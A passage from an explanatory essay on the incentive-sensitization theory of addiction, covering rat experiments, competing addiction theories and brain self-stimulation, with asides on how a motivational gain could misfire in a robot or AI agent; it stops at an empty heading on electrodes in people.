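κ is always positive. It equals 1 when the body is in the same state as during learning, and both equations then reduce to the ordinary one. Hunger raises κ for food above 1, and a full stomach lowers it below 1. Each appetite has its own κ, so a shortage of salt mainly increases wanting for salt.

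Suppose the commuter who passes the bakery has learned that a bun is worth 1, and skipping breakfast raises her κ for food to 3. Under the multiplying form, the pull of the bakery triples at once, even if she has never eaten a bun on an empty stomach. After lunch, κ and the pull both fall, but her stored estimate of the bun's worth stays at 1 throughout. Zhang and colleagues describe this separation as a firewall between motivation and learning.

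The model needs the adding form because some things change from bad to good. Very salty water is disgusting to a rat with enough sodium and delicious to one that is short of it. Suppose the rat has learned that the taste is worth −1, and a severe shortage raises log κ to 2.5, which makes κ about 12.2. Multiplying −1 by κ gives −12.2, so the salt becomes even more repulsive, whereas adding log κ to −1 gives 1.5, so the salt becomes attractive.

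| State of the body | κ | log κ | κ × r, with r = −1 | r + log κ, with r = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too much salt | 0.37 | −1 | −0.37 | −2 |
| Same as during learning | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Mild shortage | 2.7 | 1 | −2.7 | 0 |
| Severe shortage | 12.2 | 2.5 | −12.2 | 1.5 |

Multiplying a negative value by a positive κ can't make it positive. Zhang and colleagues considered allowing negative multipliers, but these would reverse an animal's preferences. If three foods are worth 3, 2 and 1, multiplying by −1 makes the favorite the most disgusting. Subtracting 4 from each gives −1, −2 and −3, which leaves the favorite as the least bad. This is closer to what usually happens when animals lose their appetite for a whole group of foods.

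The main evidence for the multiplying form comes from rats that learned a sequence of two cues followed by sugar. In the equation, κ multiplies only the reward term, which belongs to the second cue. If the sugar is worth 1, γ is 0.9, and amphetamine raises κ to 3, the second cue's value rises from 1 to 3 while the first cue's stays at 0.9. Neurons in the ventral pallidum, which receives much of the accumbens's output, normally responded most to the first cue. In rats on amphetamine or with a history of heavy doses, their response shifted toward the second cue the first few times it appeared, while their response to the sugar didn't change. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this test assumes the first cue is the best predictor and the second is the one the rat wants most.

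### Approaching a cue for disgusting salt

*Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (Robinson and Berridge, 2013) tested the theory with a cue that rats had learned to avoid. (This is Mike Robinson, not the Terry Robinson who developed the theory of addiction with Berridge.) The rats learned that when a metal lever slid out of the wall, water three times as salty as the sea would be squirted into their mouths. A lever on the opposite wall predicted sugar, and another lever predicted nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the rats turned away from the salt lever when it appeared, and some pressed themselves against the far wall.

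One night, the researchers injected the rats with drugs that imitate the body's signals of sodium shortage, a state the rats had never experienced. The next day, the salt lever came out without any salt, and the first time it appeared, the rats approached it and sniffed and nibbled the metal. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. The injections did not make the sugar lever more attractive, and the rats still ignored the lever that predicted nothing.

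Ordinary temporal-difference learning can't produce this result. If the lever's value starts at −1, the salt is now worth 1.5, and the learning rate is 0.1, a rat would have to taste the salt five times before the lever's value rose above zero. These rats hadn't tasted it even once in their new state. When they were retested several days after their sodium levels had recovered, the lever had lost most of its attraction, although they hadn't tasted the salt again. In the model, this happens because κ has returned to 1 and the stored value never changed.

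The experiment separates the current pull of a cue from the value the animal learned for it, but it doesn't separate wanting from liking. More than 80 percent of the rats made positive faces at the salt lever during the test, and they clearly liked the salt when they finally tasted it, so their wanting and liking increased together.

An agent with a world model might do the same without κ. It could recall that the lever leads to salt, infer that salt would now be good, and approach. Zhang and colleagues doubt that rats do this, partly because of experiments by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine. In those experiments, rats that had learned to press a lever for sugar later acquired an aversion to it, but they kept pressing until they had tasted the sugar again. If rats must taste a reward again after their state changes before they can plan around its new value, planning can't explain the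 salt result. The rats in the salt experiment also gnawed the metal lever, though pressing it had never delivered anything, which looks more like a misdirected urge than a plan. Still, a programmer could easily write a planner that recalculates the value of salt without tasting it, so a machine could have this ability without a separate urge.

Dopamine's role in the salt result is less certain than the behavior. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) reports that blocking dopamine receptors in the accumbens did not affect rats' appetite for salt, although it did change how much water they drank. If κ exists, it may reach salt cues by some other route.

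*Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning in the basal ganglia* (2020) also challenges the adding form, using dopamine recordings by Cone and colleagues. The adding form implies that rats short of sodium will have a larger dopamine response to a salt cue. But in rats that had learned about the cue while they had enough sodium, the response stayed near baseline even when they were short of it. The paper proposes one formula for both kinds of change, mr − r²/2, where m is the size of the need and r is now the amount the animal receives. If r is 1, the result is −0.3 when the need is 0.2 and 1.5 when the need is 2, so salt can go from bad to good without a separate adding rule. The adding equation may therefore be wrong even if the brain does rapidly adjust value for need.

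### Rats that sought out a shock

Salt is good for an animal that needs it, so those rats were behaving sensibly. In *Wanting what hurts*, Nguyen and Berridge (2025) made rats pursue something that was never good for them. The rats' chamber contained an electrified metal rod that gave a mild shock when touched. The rod took up about 2 percent of the floor, so it was easy to avoid. Whenever a rat came within 2 centimeters of it, a laser stimulated light-sensitive neurons in the central amygdala, an area that receives mesolimbic dopamine.

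In 26 rats, the laser could activate all types of neuron in the area. In 19 others, it activated only neurons with D1 receptors, one of the two main families of dopamine receptor. Control rats had the same surgery and laser but no light-sensitive neurons. Each session ended after 20 minutes, or earlier if the rat reached 20 shocks.

Over three days, the control rats took an average of 1.75 shocks per session, and by the third day they took fewer than one. The rats with all neuron types activated averaged 13.9, and the D1 group averaged 14.5. Some would have taken more without the limit of 20. On the first day, the control rats spent about two minutes kicking bedding toward the rod, as rats do when trying to bury a threat. The attracted rats spent only about 13 seconds on this, and most of them nibbled, bit or chewed the rod. Stimulating two other types of neuron produced no attraction, but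 one of those groups had only four rats and the other had eight.

Nguyen and Berridge then hid the rod by putting a barrier the size of a shoebox across the chamber. Each time a rat climbed over and touched the rod, an experimenter lifted the rat back to the safe side. In 20 minutes, rats with all neuron types activated climbed over and got a shock 12.4 times on average, D1 rats 9.9 times, and controls 1.4 times. The rats worked to reach the rod, so their attraction to it was more than an inability to move away.

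On the fourth day of the original test, the laser stayed off but the rod still gave shocks. The rats with all neuron types activated took an average of 3 shocks, and the D1 rats took 2.1. When the laser came back on the next day, both groups again took more than 11. If the rats had learned a high value for the rod, one might expect them to give it up more gradually. The sudden drop looks more like the loss of a temporary boost from the laser. This isn't conclusive, because a rat that approached the rod and felt no stimulation could have quickly learned that conditions had changed.

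The rats might also have put up with the shocks because they enjoyed the laser. To test this, Nguyen and Berridge let them earn one-second bursts of laser, without shocks, by poking their noses into a hole or touching a spout. Seven of 19 rats with all neuron types activated did not work for the laser, nor did four of 16 D1 rats. Yet these 11 rats had been strongly attracted to the rod, taking about 14 shocks per session. The rats that did work for the laser had taken about 17. The difference was not statistically significant, but the groups were small, so the laser could still have been part of the attraction for some animals.

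Better evidence against the laser explanation is that no rat avoided the shocks by sitting next to the rod without touching it. A rat that did this would still have had the stimulation, because the laser came on whenever a rat was within 2 centimeters of the rod. Nguyen and Berridge also suggest that the shocks helped to create the attraction. When they used a dummy rod that triggered the laser but gave no shock, the rats touched it no more than control rats did. This evidence is weaker, because the attracted rats still touched the dummy 18 to 20 times and the comparison group had only four animals.

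The central amygdala can affect how much things hurt, but the stimulation doesn't seem to have numbed the pain. The rats still flinched when they touched the rod, and they avoided it almost as soon as the laser stopped. In an earlier study, similar stimulation strengthened rats' fear when the researchers paired it with a frightening cue. Nguyen and Berridge think the rats probably wanted the rod itself and not the shocks, which probably remained unpleasant. The stimulation can also attach wanting to ordinary rewards. In the earlier study, rats that received it with sugar pursued sugar and ignored cocaine, while rats that received it with cocaine did the reverse.

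The laser behaved like a large log κ added to the rod's negative value, making it positive. Multiplying that value by a large κ would have made the rod more repulsive. Nobody measured κ in these rats, so this is an interpretation, but the behavior is hard to explain with a single number for how good the animal expects an outcome to be.

### Rolls's objection

Edmund Rolls, a neuroscientist who has recorded from the reward areas of monkeys for decades, thinks that such cases give a misleading picture of normal motivation. He thinks a bodily need makes us want something by making it more rewarding. Wanting and liking rose and fell together when he and his colleagues fed people one food until they were full. The food's pleasantness fell to about zero, along with the response to it in the orbitofrontal cortex, but people who then got an unexpected second course of a different food found it pleasant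 and ate more. Similarly, neurons in the same region in monkeys responded to the taste or sight of a food only while the monkey was still hungry for it.

Rolls accepts that wanting and liking can separate, but says that this often involves artificial interference with dopamine, as in addiction to cocaine or amphetamine. The shock-rod rats, with light-sensitive neurons and lasers in their brains, fit this description closely. Rolls would also expect the result of the salt experiment, in which the rats came to like the salt as well as want it.

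Berridge and his colleagues agree that wanting and liking usually go together, but they claim that separate mechanisms produce them. Interfering with one mechanism is a good way to test this. If cutting one wire turns off a car's radio but not its headlights, the two must be on separate circuits, even if the driver always switches them on together. Such interference can also happen outside a laboratory. The parasite *Toxoplasma gondii* can infect a rodent's brain and make the animal approach the smell of cat urine, which it would normally avoid, although this doesn't show whether the animal likes the smell.

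Rolls is probably right that wanting and liking rarely separate in a healthy animal. But an engineer who copies the brain's reward circuitry copies a structure that can fail under interference. Even if it fails only then, that is a problem in a machine, where interference is likely because programmers change its settings and its sensors can break.

### Why an engineer might build the gain in

Suppose a delivery robot has learned that reaching a charger is worth 1 and delivering a parcel is worth 3. When its battery is nearly empty, it should go to a charger first. If the battery level sets a κ for charging, a low battery could raise κ to 5, immediately increasing the pull of every known charger from 1 to 5. A full battery could lower κ to 0.1. The robot doesn't have to run out of power a few times to learn this or relearn the value of charging afterward.

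It could instead store a separate value for each battery level, but it would then have to learn each value from experience. The 2020 basal ganglia paper simulates a similar choice. An agent that learned a separate value for each of 4 or 10 bands of need took many more trials to estimate values well than an agent with a built-in rule for how need affects value. Learning was slower with more bands.

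If the battery sensor sticks at "nearly empty," the gain κ stays at 5, and the robot keeps returning to the charger with a full battery while its parcels pile up. It gets very little reward for this, so it isn't hacking its reward. Its value estimates are still correct, at 1 for charging and 3 for a delivery, so an engineer inspecting them would find nothing wrong. More training wouldn't help, because prediction errors correct only the stored values, not κ. Fixing the sensor would end the behavior at once, much as switching off the laser did in the rats. Redish's surge, by contrast, would leave the agent with distorted values to unlearn even after the surge stopped.

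The choice between multiplying and adding also affects safety. Suppose the robot has learned that driving onto a staircase is worth −1. A faulty gain that adds 2.5 would make it seek out stairs. A positive multiplier can't do that, although one close to zero would make the robot almost indifferent to stairs. An engineer could therefore use only multiplication and apply it only to rewards, leaving the robot's estimates of harm unchanged. The robot then couldn't treat something harmful as suddenly useful, as the salt-deprived rats did, but most machines could probably do without that ability. Capping κ at 5 would ensure that a charger worth 1 never outweighed anything worth more than 5.

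A robot that plans ahead could avoid the separate gain. It would feed the battery level into its reward function, simulate arriving at the charger, and calculate how much good the charge would do. This takes more computation and a good world model, but the robot would pursue a charger only if it expected the charge to be worth having. It could still be wrong, especially with a broken sensor, but the mistake would show up in its predictions, where an engineer could find it and further training could correct it.

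## How wanting becomes compulsive, and rival explanations of addiction

The wanting in the shock-rod rats and the delivery robot lasts only as long as its cause, but addiction can persist after a person stops taking the drug. People often complete detoxification, have no remaining withdrawal symptoms, and start using again months or years later. If excessive wanting is responsible, something must sustain it long after the drug has left the body.

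In their incentive-sensitization theory, Robinson and Berridge propose that drugs leave some people with a dopamine system that overreacts to anything associated with the drug. Other researchers attribute addiction to withdrawal, habit, weak self-control or ordinary choice. An engineer would have to copy a different part of the brain under each explanation for addiction to appear in a machine.

### A response that grows with use

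Many drug effects weaken with repetition, but in the 1980s researchers became interested in some that grow stronger. When rats receive occasional doses of cocaine or amphetamine, later doses make them more active than earlier ones did, and the same dose releases more dopamine in their brains. This *sensitization* can persist for months or years after the last dose, in people as well as rats.

At first, Robinson and Berridge didn't connect sensitization with addiction, because if dopamine produced pleasure, a sensitized user should enjoy each dose more and need less of the drug, which isn't what happens in addiction. But if dopamine drives wanting, as their rat experiments suggested, the user will want the drug more and more without enjoying it any more than before.

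According to the theory, this happens when a vulnerable person takes a drug repeatedly, with breaks. The drug and its cues begin to set off larger bursts of dopamine. A pipe, a street corner or a vivid memory of getting high can then trigger an urge out of proportion to the pleasure the drug gives. Withdrawal fades within days or weeks, but the heightened response to cues remains, so one encounter with a cue can start a relapse years later.

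Breaks in drug use seem to matter. When rats can take cocaine for six or more hours a day, tolerance hides their sensitization for the first few weeks after they stop. Rats that take it in short binges with pauses, as most human users do, show stronger sensitization and more addiction-like behavior.

The gain κ from Zhang and colleagues' model can represent all this if it grows with use. Suppose each dose gives a reward of 1 and permanently adds 0.02 to the user's κ for the drug. The drug's learned value correctly stays at 1, but its pull reaches 1.5 after 25 doses and 3 after 100. From the 26th dose on, the drug attracts the user more than a family dinner worth 1.5. A year of abstinence leaves κ the same, because only doses change it.

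An engineer who gives a robot a gain like κ can tie it to the robot's present needs and leave out its growth, which has no obvious use in a machine. The gain could still grow if the robot adjusted its own gains through experience.

A sensitized system is overactive only in some situations. Flight attendants who smoke typically feel little craving during a long flight, when they know they can't smoke, but start to crave a cigarette as landing approaches. Cocaine users have shown sensitized dopamine responses in brain scans when researchers let them prepare the drug with their usual equipment, but not when the equipment was missing. An engineer who tested a sensitized agent only in a bare, unfamiliar environment might therefore find nothing wrong with it.

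The theory does not require liking to fall. Someone who enjoys heroin as much as ever still fits the theory if their wanting has outgrown their enjoyment. Robinson and Berridge accept some of the blame for the mistaken belief that liking must fall, because a figure in their original 1993 paper showed it in moderate decline. They drew it that way to accommodate colleagues who believed that drugs become less pleasurable with use.

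Exposure alone does not cause addiction either. Only 25 to 40 percent of people who try heroin become addicted, and fewer than 4 percent of those who take prescribed opioids for pain develop problematic use. Genes, hormones, past stress and the setting in which someone takes a drug affect sensitization. Many people who abuse drugs in their late teens or twenties stop on their own by their thirties or forties, and Robinson and Berridge suspect that many of them never became strongly sensitized. This explanation would be circular if addiction were the only evidence of sensitization, so the theory depends on independent measures, such as brain responses to drug cues. Some studies have found that stronger responses predict relapse.

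A thousand copies of an agent would lack this natural variation. They would all start with the same susceptibility, so if one was vulnerable, the rest probably would be too.

### Drinkers over ten years

The best long-term evidence on wanting and liking in people comes from King, Vena and colleagues (2021), in *Subjective Responses to Alcohol*. They recruited 190 light and heavy drinkers aged 21 to 35, none of whom had ever been dependent on alcohol. Each participant drank alcohol on one day and a placebo on another, without knowing which was which, in a laboratory furnished like a living room. The alcohol dose was about four standard American drinks for a 70-kilogram person. At intervals over the next three hours, participants rated on a 100-point scale how much they liked the effect and how much they wanted more. The researchers repeated the test five and ten years later.

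By the end of the study, 39 of the 184 remaining participants had alcohol use disorder. At the first test, these 39 had responded to alcohol with more liking and wanting than the others. The gap in wanting grew over the decade. The gap in liking grew about half as fast, and that increase was not statistically significant.

These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that alcohol stops being enjoyable as people become addicted to it. They give weaker support to the idea that wanting and liking separate, because one measure can show a statistically significant rise while another does not, even when the difference between them is small. The article reports no direct test of whether wanting rose faster than liking. Participants also rated their conscious desire for more of a drink they had just finished, which may differ from the urge to drink they would feel when walking past a bar.

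Fischman's cocaine users kept choosing a dose they called placebo, which is evidence that a drug can attract effort without conscious desire. But they had all used cocaine before, so the experiment can't show whether repeated use had strengthened the attraction. Unconscious wanting may also occur without drugs. In another experiment that Robinson and Berridge describe, researchers flashed happy or angry faces too briefly for ordinary adults to notice, and the faces still changed how much the adults wanted a drink afterward.

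### Compulsions caused by medication

Parkinson's disease allows a more direct test, because its treatment acts on dopamine receptors. Unmedicated patients are less likely than other people to abuse drugs or develop behavioral addictions. But some patients who take dopamine agonists, drugs that mimic dopamine, begin to gamble, shop, eat or pursue sex compulsively. Robinson and Berridge say this may happen to as many as 45 percent of patients who take these drugs.

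That figure comes from Corvol and colleagues (2018), in *Longitudinal analysis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease*, who interviewed 411 patients every year for up to five years. Of the 306 who had no impulse control disorder at the start, an estimated 46 percent would develop one within five years. The estimate was 52 percent for people who had ever taken an agonist and 12 percent for those who never had. During the study, 94 of the 306 (31 percent) developed a disorder, according to the American Academy of Neurology's *Half of Those on Parkinson's Drugs May Develop Impulse Control Problems* (2018). The 46 percent estimate is higher because it allows for patients whom the researchers followed for less than five years.

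Fewer people have a disorder at any one time. In the same study, that share rose from 20 percent at the start to 33 percent after five years. *Clinical aspects of impulsive-compulsive behaviors under dopaminergic treatment* (Wolfschlag, Ståhl and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 349 studies, mostly of Parkinson's patients, and found that most estimates lay between 15 and 35 percent, with extremes from about 6 percent in some East Asian groups to more than 50 percent elsewhere.

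Much of this range probably depends on whom researchers ask and what they count. In one Swiss study, relatives reported hypersexuality in 55 percent of patients, but only 17 percent of patients reported it themselves. *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder* (Binck, Pauly and colleagues, 2020) used a single item from a standard Parkinson's rating scale and found problems in 15 percent of patients on agonists and 7 percent of the rest. *The Parkinson's Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study*, a European survey, counted a wider range of behaviors, including excessive hobbies, and found them in about 45 percent of all patients.

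The drugs have similar effects in people who don't have Parkinson's. *A systematic review and meta-analysis on impulse-control disorders* (Bilbao, Serralunga and colleagues, 2026) combined studies of people with tumors of the pituitary gland, which doctors often treat with agonists. The odds of an impulse-control disorder were 2.4 times as high in patients who took the drugs as in people who didn't. All the studies had a serious risk of bias, and some used very loose criteria for identifying a disorder. In one Australian study, 61 percent of treated patients screened positive, but so did 42 percent of healthy people.

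Agonists can clearly cause compulsive behavior, but it's less clear that they do so through sensitization. Some evidence fits sensitization well. In one scanning study, patients with behavioral addictions or compulsive overuse of their medication looked at images related to their compulsions after taking levodopa, which the brain converts to dopamine. They released more dopamine than other patients. Among those who overused their medication, dopamine release also correlated with how much they wanted the drug, but not with how much they liked it.

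But an agonist might amplify wanting only while it is in the body, as the laser did in the rats. The urges should then stop soon after the patient stops taking the drug, whereas sensitization should make them last for years. The evidence seems to fall between these two predictions. Of 30 patients in Corvol's study who stopped taking agonists, half were free of the problem after a year. Robinson and Berridge could reply that a sensitized system still needs a trigger, and that stopping the drug removes the strongest one. Another possibility is that agonists interfere with learning. They keep receptors active even when dopamine neurons slow down after a disappointment, so a gambler might learn too little from losing.

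Dopamine agonists lead to gambling and compulsive sex more often in men, and to compulsive shopping and eating more often in women. The drugs seem to amplify attractions that people already have. This variety of compulsions should worry engineers, because a designer who raised one general gain in an AI agent might find it hard to predict which of its many goals the agent would pursue compulsively.

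### Why uncertain rewards attract

Gambling can become compulsive without any drug. An ordinary temporal-difference agent assigns half as much value to a cue that leads to food half the time as to one that always does. Yet rats are more attracted to the unreliable cue. Uncertain rewards also make rats respond more strongly to amphetamine later and take more of it, so uncertainty may sensitize the dopamine system much as a drug does. Robinson and Berridge developed their theory to explain drug addiction, but now think that gambling, food or sex alone can sensitize some people.

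An attraction to uncertainty can be useful, because an agent has the most to learn where it can't yet predict what will happen. A programmer might add a bonus for exploring uncertain options, which should shrink as the agent learns the odds. If the bonus instead depends on whether the next outcome is unpredictable, it will never shrink for a fair coin, and the agent could keep flipping the coin long after it has learned the odds.

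### Whether the theory covers opioids

Most of the early evidence for the theory came from stimulants such as cocaine. Robinson and Berridge (2026), in *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?*, argue that it also applies to opioids. Critics think dopamine matters much less in opioid addiction, and their strongest evidence comes from brain scans. In one study, people with heroin addiction received 50 milligrams of heroin intravenously and felt a euphoric high, but the scans showed no change in striatal dopamine. A later study by the same group also found no dopamine release when users merely expected heroin.

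Robinson and Berridge point out that the participants were taking methadone, itself an opioid, and were scanned 24 hours after their last dose, when tolerance could have hidden any sensitization. The scans are also insensitive. In one calibration study, dopamine had to rise fivefold to change the measurement by 10 percent, so the 8 to 9 percent change that morphine produced in people who had used opioids without becoming dependent could reflect a large release. Another opioid, remifentanil, also seemed to raise dopamine in healthy people, although a third, alfentanil, seemed to lower it in one region.

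The heroin result is evidence against the view that dopamine produces pleasure, which Robinson and Berridge don't hold. To support their theory, researchers would need to show that heroin *cues* release extra dopamine in addicted people, preferably some weeks after they stop using. Many studies have found that opioid cues activate the accumbens and related areas, but the scans measure blood flow, which can't show whether dopamine was released. Cues for heroin and fentanyl activate dopamine neurons in rats, which makes the theory plausible for opioids, but direct human evidence is still missing. If opioids turn out to create compulsive urges by another route, a designer couldn't rule out such urges in an AI just by leaving out a dopamine-like gain.

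### Withdrawal and the falling set point

For much of the 20th century, the standard explanation of addiction was that people start taking drugs for pleasure and keep taking them to escape withdrawal. In opponent-process theory, the brain responds to a drug's pleasant effect with an unpleasant reaction that restores the balance. With repeated use, this reaction grows stronger and lasts longer, so the user enjoys the drug less, feels worse without it, and eventually takes it mainly for relief. George Koob and his colleagues have linked the unpleasant reaction to a stress chemical called CRF in and around the amygdala.

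A good deal of evidence supports this account. Alcohol and opioids can cause severe withdrawal, and Robinson and Berridge accept that many people take drugs to relieve it. Some scans of addicted people show fewer D2 dopamine receptors than normal, as one would expect if their reward systems had become less responsive. King and colleagues also mention studies in which alcohol activated the accumbens less in heavy drinkers than in light ones.

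Their own results showed the opposite, since the people who developed alcohol use disorder still enjoyed alcohol after ten years. But 20 of the 39 had only a mild disorder. Ray, Green and Grodin (2021), in *Neurobiological Models of Alcohol Use Disorder in Humans*, argue that the study may have missed a later stage in which people drink to escape a persistent bad mood. This objection is fair, and answering it would require a study of more severely affected drinkers.

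Relapse is the main difficulty for the theory. If people took drugs only to relieve distress, their addiction should end when the distress does, but many relapse after withdrawal is over. In one study, cocaine users had fairly mild symptoms when they stopped and showed no sign of lasting mood problems over 28 days. The low receptor counts may also be a result of heavy drug use rather than its cause. Rats will sometimes seek out CRF stimulation, so CRF can't always cause distress.

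A machine would need a set point that falls with use. Suppose a drug always lifts an agent's reward level by 10 points, and each dose moves its set point a tenth of the remaining way from 0 toward −10. After 20 doses, the set point is about −8.8, and another dose lifts the agent only to about 1.2. The agent now takes the drug mostly for relief. But the dose still adds 10 points, so an agent that maximizes only its immediate reward has no stronger reason to take it than before. The falling set point would make the agent more driven to take the drug only if the agent weighed bad states more heavily than good ones, or if nothing else could relieve the deficit.

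An agent that looked far enough ahead would see that every dose lowers its future resting level, and might never start. A designer could also keep the set point fixed. Adjusting to a typical level of reward keeps the reward signal within a range the learning system can handle, but a designer can rescale the signal for learning without making the agent's resting state worse.

### Habit

The psychologist Edwin Guthrie once told a visitor that eating an apple was a splendid way to avoid smoking. The visitor pointed out that Guthrie was smoking. Guthrie usually lit a cigarette after eating, and had done so without noticing.

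Barry Everitt, Trevor Robbins and others think habits like this take over as addiction develops. Researchers usually test for habit by training an animal to work for a reward and then making the reward unattractive. If the animal keeps working, they infer that it is repeating a stored action without considering the outcome. Some drug-seeking animals do keep working. Habit theorists also think control over drug seeking shifts toward the dorsolateral striatum, a region involved in well-practiced movements. Cocaine cues strongly activate that region in addicted people.

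Robinson and Berridge reply that an animal might also keep working because of excessive wanting. The involvement of the dorsolateral striatum doesn't show that the behavior is a habit, because that region contributes to wanting too. Rodents will work to have it stimulated, and addicted people with larger dopamine increases there in response to cocaine cues report more craving. Producing drug habits in animals usually takes special training schedules that may not resemble human drug use.

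A stored action also can't explain how people obtain drugs, which requires finding money, locating a dealer and coping when the dealer disappears. *Frustration brake failure hypothesis of substance use disorders* (Mármol Contreras, Sanchez Rivas and colleagues, 2026) cites a report in which roughly 30 percent of property offenders in state prisons said they had committed their crimes to get money for drugs. Everitt and his colleagues have suggested that addictive habits have a "Must Do!" quality, but if that means an intense urge, their explanation depends mostly on wanting.

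This failure would appear in a brain-like agent only if it had cached habits, which it almost certainly would. Many AI systems already choose actions directly from what they have learned, without working out the consequences each time. This saves a lot of computation, so few designers would want to give it up. As with Guthrie's cigarette, the agent would probably repeat an old action in a familiar setting after the action had stopped being useful. An action-repetition signal like the one Greenstreet and colleagues found in mice would make such lapses more persistent. A designer could reduce them by having the agent check its cached choices against a plan whenever the stakes are high.

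### Weak control by planning

Other researchers emphasize the failure to resist an urge. In Warren Bickel's theory, an impulsive system that favors immediate rewards competes with an executive system that gives weight to future ones, and addiction disrupts the balance between them. There is considerable evidence that people with addictions have problems in the prefrontal cortex, which supports planning and self-control. Some have these problems before they take drugs, and taking drugs can make the problems worse.

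Robinson and Berridge have accepted for more than 20 years that poor self-control contributes to addiction, but they think the urge comes first, because poor self-control does little harm to someone without strong urges. The two problems are hard to separate because they can occur together. For example, some rats approach a cue that predicts food, while others go to where the food will arrive. The rats that approach the cue also have weaker prefrontal control over their attention.

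Mármol Contreras and colleagues propose a more specific failure, in which frustration no longer reduces motivation in some people with addictions, even though they still feel it. Usually, when something blocks a goal, people and animals try harder for a while and then give up. This failure could explain why someone keeps looking for a drug despite rising prices and lost suppliers. The researchers acknowledge that no clinical study has directly tested whether drug use weakens frustration's effect on motivation.

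For a machine to fail this way, its planner would have to be too weak to overrule its learned urges. A designer would want to strengthen the planner, since planning is among an agent's most useful abilities. But a stronger planner helps only if it judges outcomes by something other than how strong the inflated urge is. Otherwise, it will find better ways to satisfy the urge, as people with addictions do when they plan, often ingeniously, to get their drug.

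A designer could leave out the frustration brake by accident. A robot that copied the brain's wanting without this brake might keep trying to reach a blocked charger forever. A simple limit on failed attempts would make it stop and ask for help.

### Addiction as choice

The psychologist Nick Heather and others doubt that addiction is ever compulsive. They think drug use is a choice like other choices, however unwise. Addicted people respond to prices, threats and rewards for abstinence, and many quit when their circumstances change. This is hard to explain if something forces them to take drugs.

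Robinson and Berridge think excessive wanting acts through choice, by distorting it. They agree that addiction is unlike Aristotle's example of compulsion, being carried off by a strong wind. They compare it to starvation, which makes people obsess about food and dream of it. A starving person can turn down a meal, but may not be able to keep refusing. People born without leptin, a hormone that signals fullness, can crave food constantly even when they are obese.

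Someone who has a 99 percent chance of resisting each urge, independently of the others, has only a 37 percent chance of resisting 100 in a row and a 5 percent chance of resisting 300. This person could truthfully say that they were able to refuse every time, yet they would almost certainly relapse eventually. But the same arithmetic applies to ordinary temptations, such as a dieter's urge to eat cake, so it can't establish that addiction involves an abnormal urge.

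If the choice theorists are right, a brain-like agent can behave like an addict without any special fault, as long as it has a tempting option whose harms come later or fall on someone else. A designer can't remove the agent's ability to choose, so the remedy is to change what the agent is rewarded for or how heavily it weighs future outcomes.

An engineer could tell such an agent from one with a sensitized gain by comparing the agent's choices with its own value estimates. The first agent picks the drug because it expects the drug to be worth more overall, while the one with the sensitized gain picks a drug it values at 1 over a dinner it values at 1.5.

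## Self-stimulation in animals and people

A drug spreads through the whole brain, so it's hard to tell which of its effects keeps someone taking it. An electrode excites only a small area, and researchers can connect it to a pedal so that the animal gets stimulation only when it presses. An animal with such a pedal is the closest thing in biology to an agent that can set its own reward signal.

### The first rats

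The psychologist James Olds discovered the effect by accident in the early 1950s. *Pleasure Centers in the Brain*, an account he later wrote for Caltech, describes how he put a rat in an enclosure about three feet square and gave its brain a half-second pulse whenever it entered one corner. The rat left the corner and came back, then left again and came back sooner. After the third pulse it stayed. Olds could soon lead it to any corner an observer chose.

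Olds and his colleague Peter Milner had trouble repeating this at first, because some rats with electrodes near the same spot avoided the current. They then let rats stimulate themselves by pressing a lever, and reported the results in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* (1954). According to NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*, rats pressed for pulses to the septal area, near the middle of the forebrain, about as readily as animals work for natural rewards.

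*Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) reports how often rats pressed a pedal to stimulate different parts of their brains. The pedal was in front of the box's only opening, so a rat that got no current still stepped on it about 25 times in the first hour while looking out. With an electrode in one of the best places, a rat began searching the box after its first pulse, and within a minute or two it was pressing once or twice a second.

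| Where the electrode was | Presses per hour |
|---|---|
| Midbrain, near the interpeduncular nucleus | Up to 7,000 |
| Back of the hypothalamus | Often about 5,000 |
| Front of the hypothalamus | 400 to 1,100 |
| Below the septal area (one rat) | About 750 |
| Front of the forebrain | About 200 |
| No current, after the first hour | 5 or fewer |

Some of Olds's colleagues doubted that the current was a reward. They thought a large, excited animal in a small box might hit a big pedal by accident, or each pulse might leave something like an itch that the next pulse relieved. Olds answered both objections with a maze. Rats that ran it for brain stimulation took more than 100 seconds on their first run, but their first runs on the next three days took about 50, 30 and 12 seconds. They hadn't had a pulse since the day before, so an itch would have had time to fade.

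### Rats that gave up food

Olds also made rats cross an electrified grid to reach the next pedal. In 1958 he estimated that the drive for stimulation was sometimes at least twice as strong as the hunger of a rat that had gone a day without food. He later wrote that rats put up with four times as much foot shock for stimulation as hungry rats did for food.

Some rats prefer stimulation to food they badly need. Olds described rats that could eat for only 45 minutes a day, just long enough for an adequate meal. When he offered stimulation during the same 45 minutes, they almost stopped eating and would have starved if he had not stepped in. A popular version of this research, in which rats press the lever until they die, leaves out the feeding schedule that made this preference so dangerous. Rats with longer access to stimulation stopped to rest. One pressed the lever more than 2,000 times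 an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then started again at the same rate.

Some rats keep eating and drinking even when they could stimulate their brains instead. In *The self-deprivation phenomenon*, Rossi and Stutz (1978) gave 16 rats a choice between stimulation and water, and later between stimulation and food. The rats could get the water or food only during a 30-minute session each day. Over four days of each test, the same eight rats almost completely neglected the water or food, while the other eight kept pressing for it. All 16 had already shown that they would work for stimulation. Six others had left the experiment because they didn't press often enough, so the rats that neglected food and water were a minority of the 22 that had surgery.

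The electrode's position seems to have made the difference. Seven of the eight had it in the medial forebrain bundle, a tract of fibers that runs through the hypothalamus and links the midbrain to the forebrain. The eighth had it in the ventral tegmental area, which contains many of the mesolimbic dopamine neurons. The rats that kept eating had no electrode in either place, and they had also pressed less for stimulation before the choice began. Rossi and Stutz therefore couldn't tell whether the location mattered in itself or only because stimulation there was more rewarding.

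To test whether the current disrupted the rats' hunger, for example by making them feel full, Rossi and Stutz recorded when each rat stimulated itself, then replayed the same pattern of pulses while only the food or water lever worked. The rats pressed for food and water as much as they did without the pulses. They neglected food and water only when they had to choose between those and stimulation. A standard reinforcement learning agent would behave similarly, because reward that arrives regardless of its actions gives it no reason to prefer one action to another.

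### Electrodes in people

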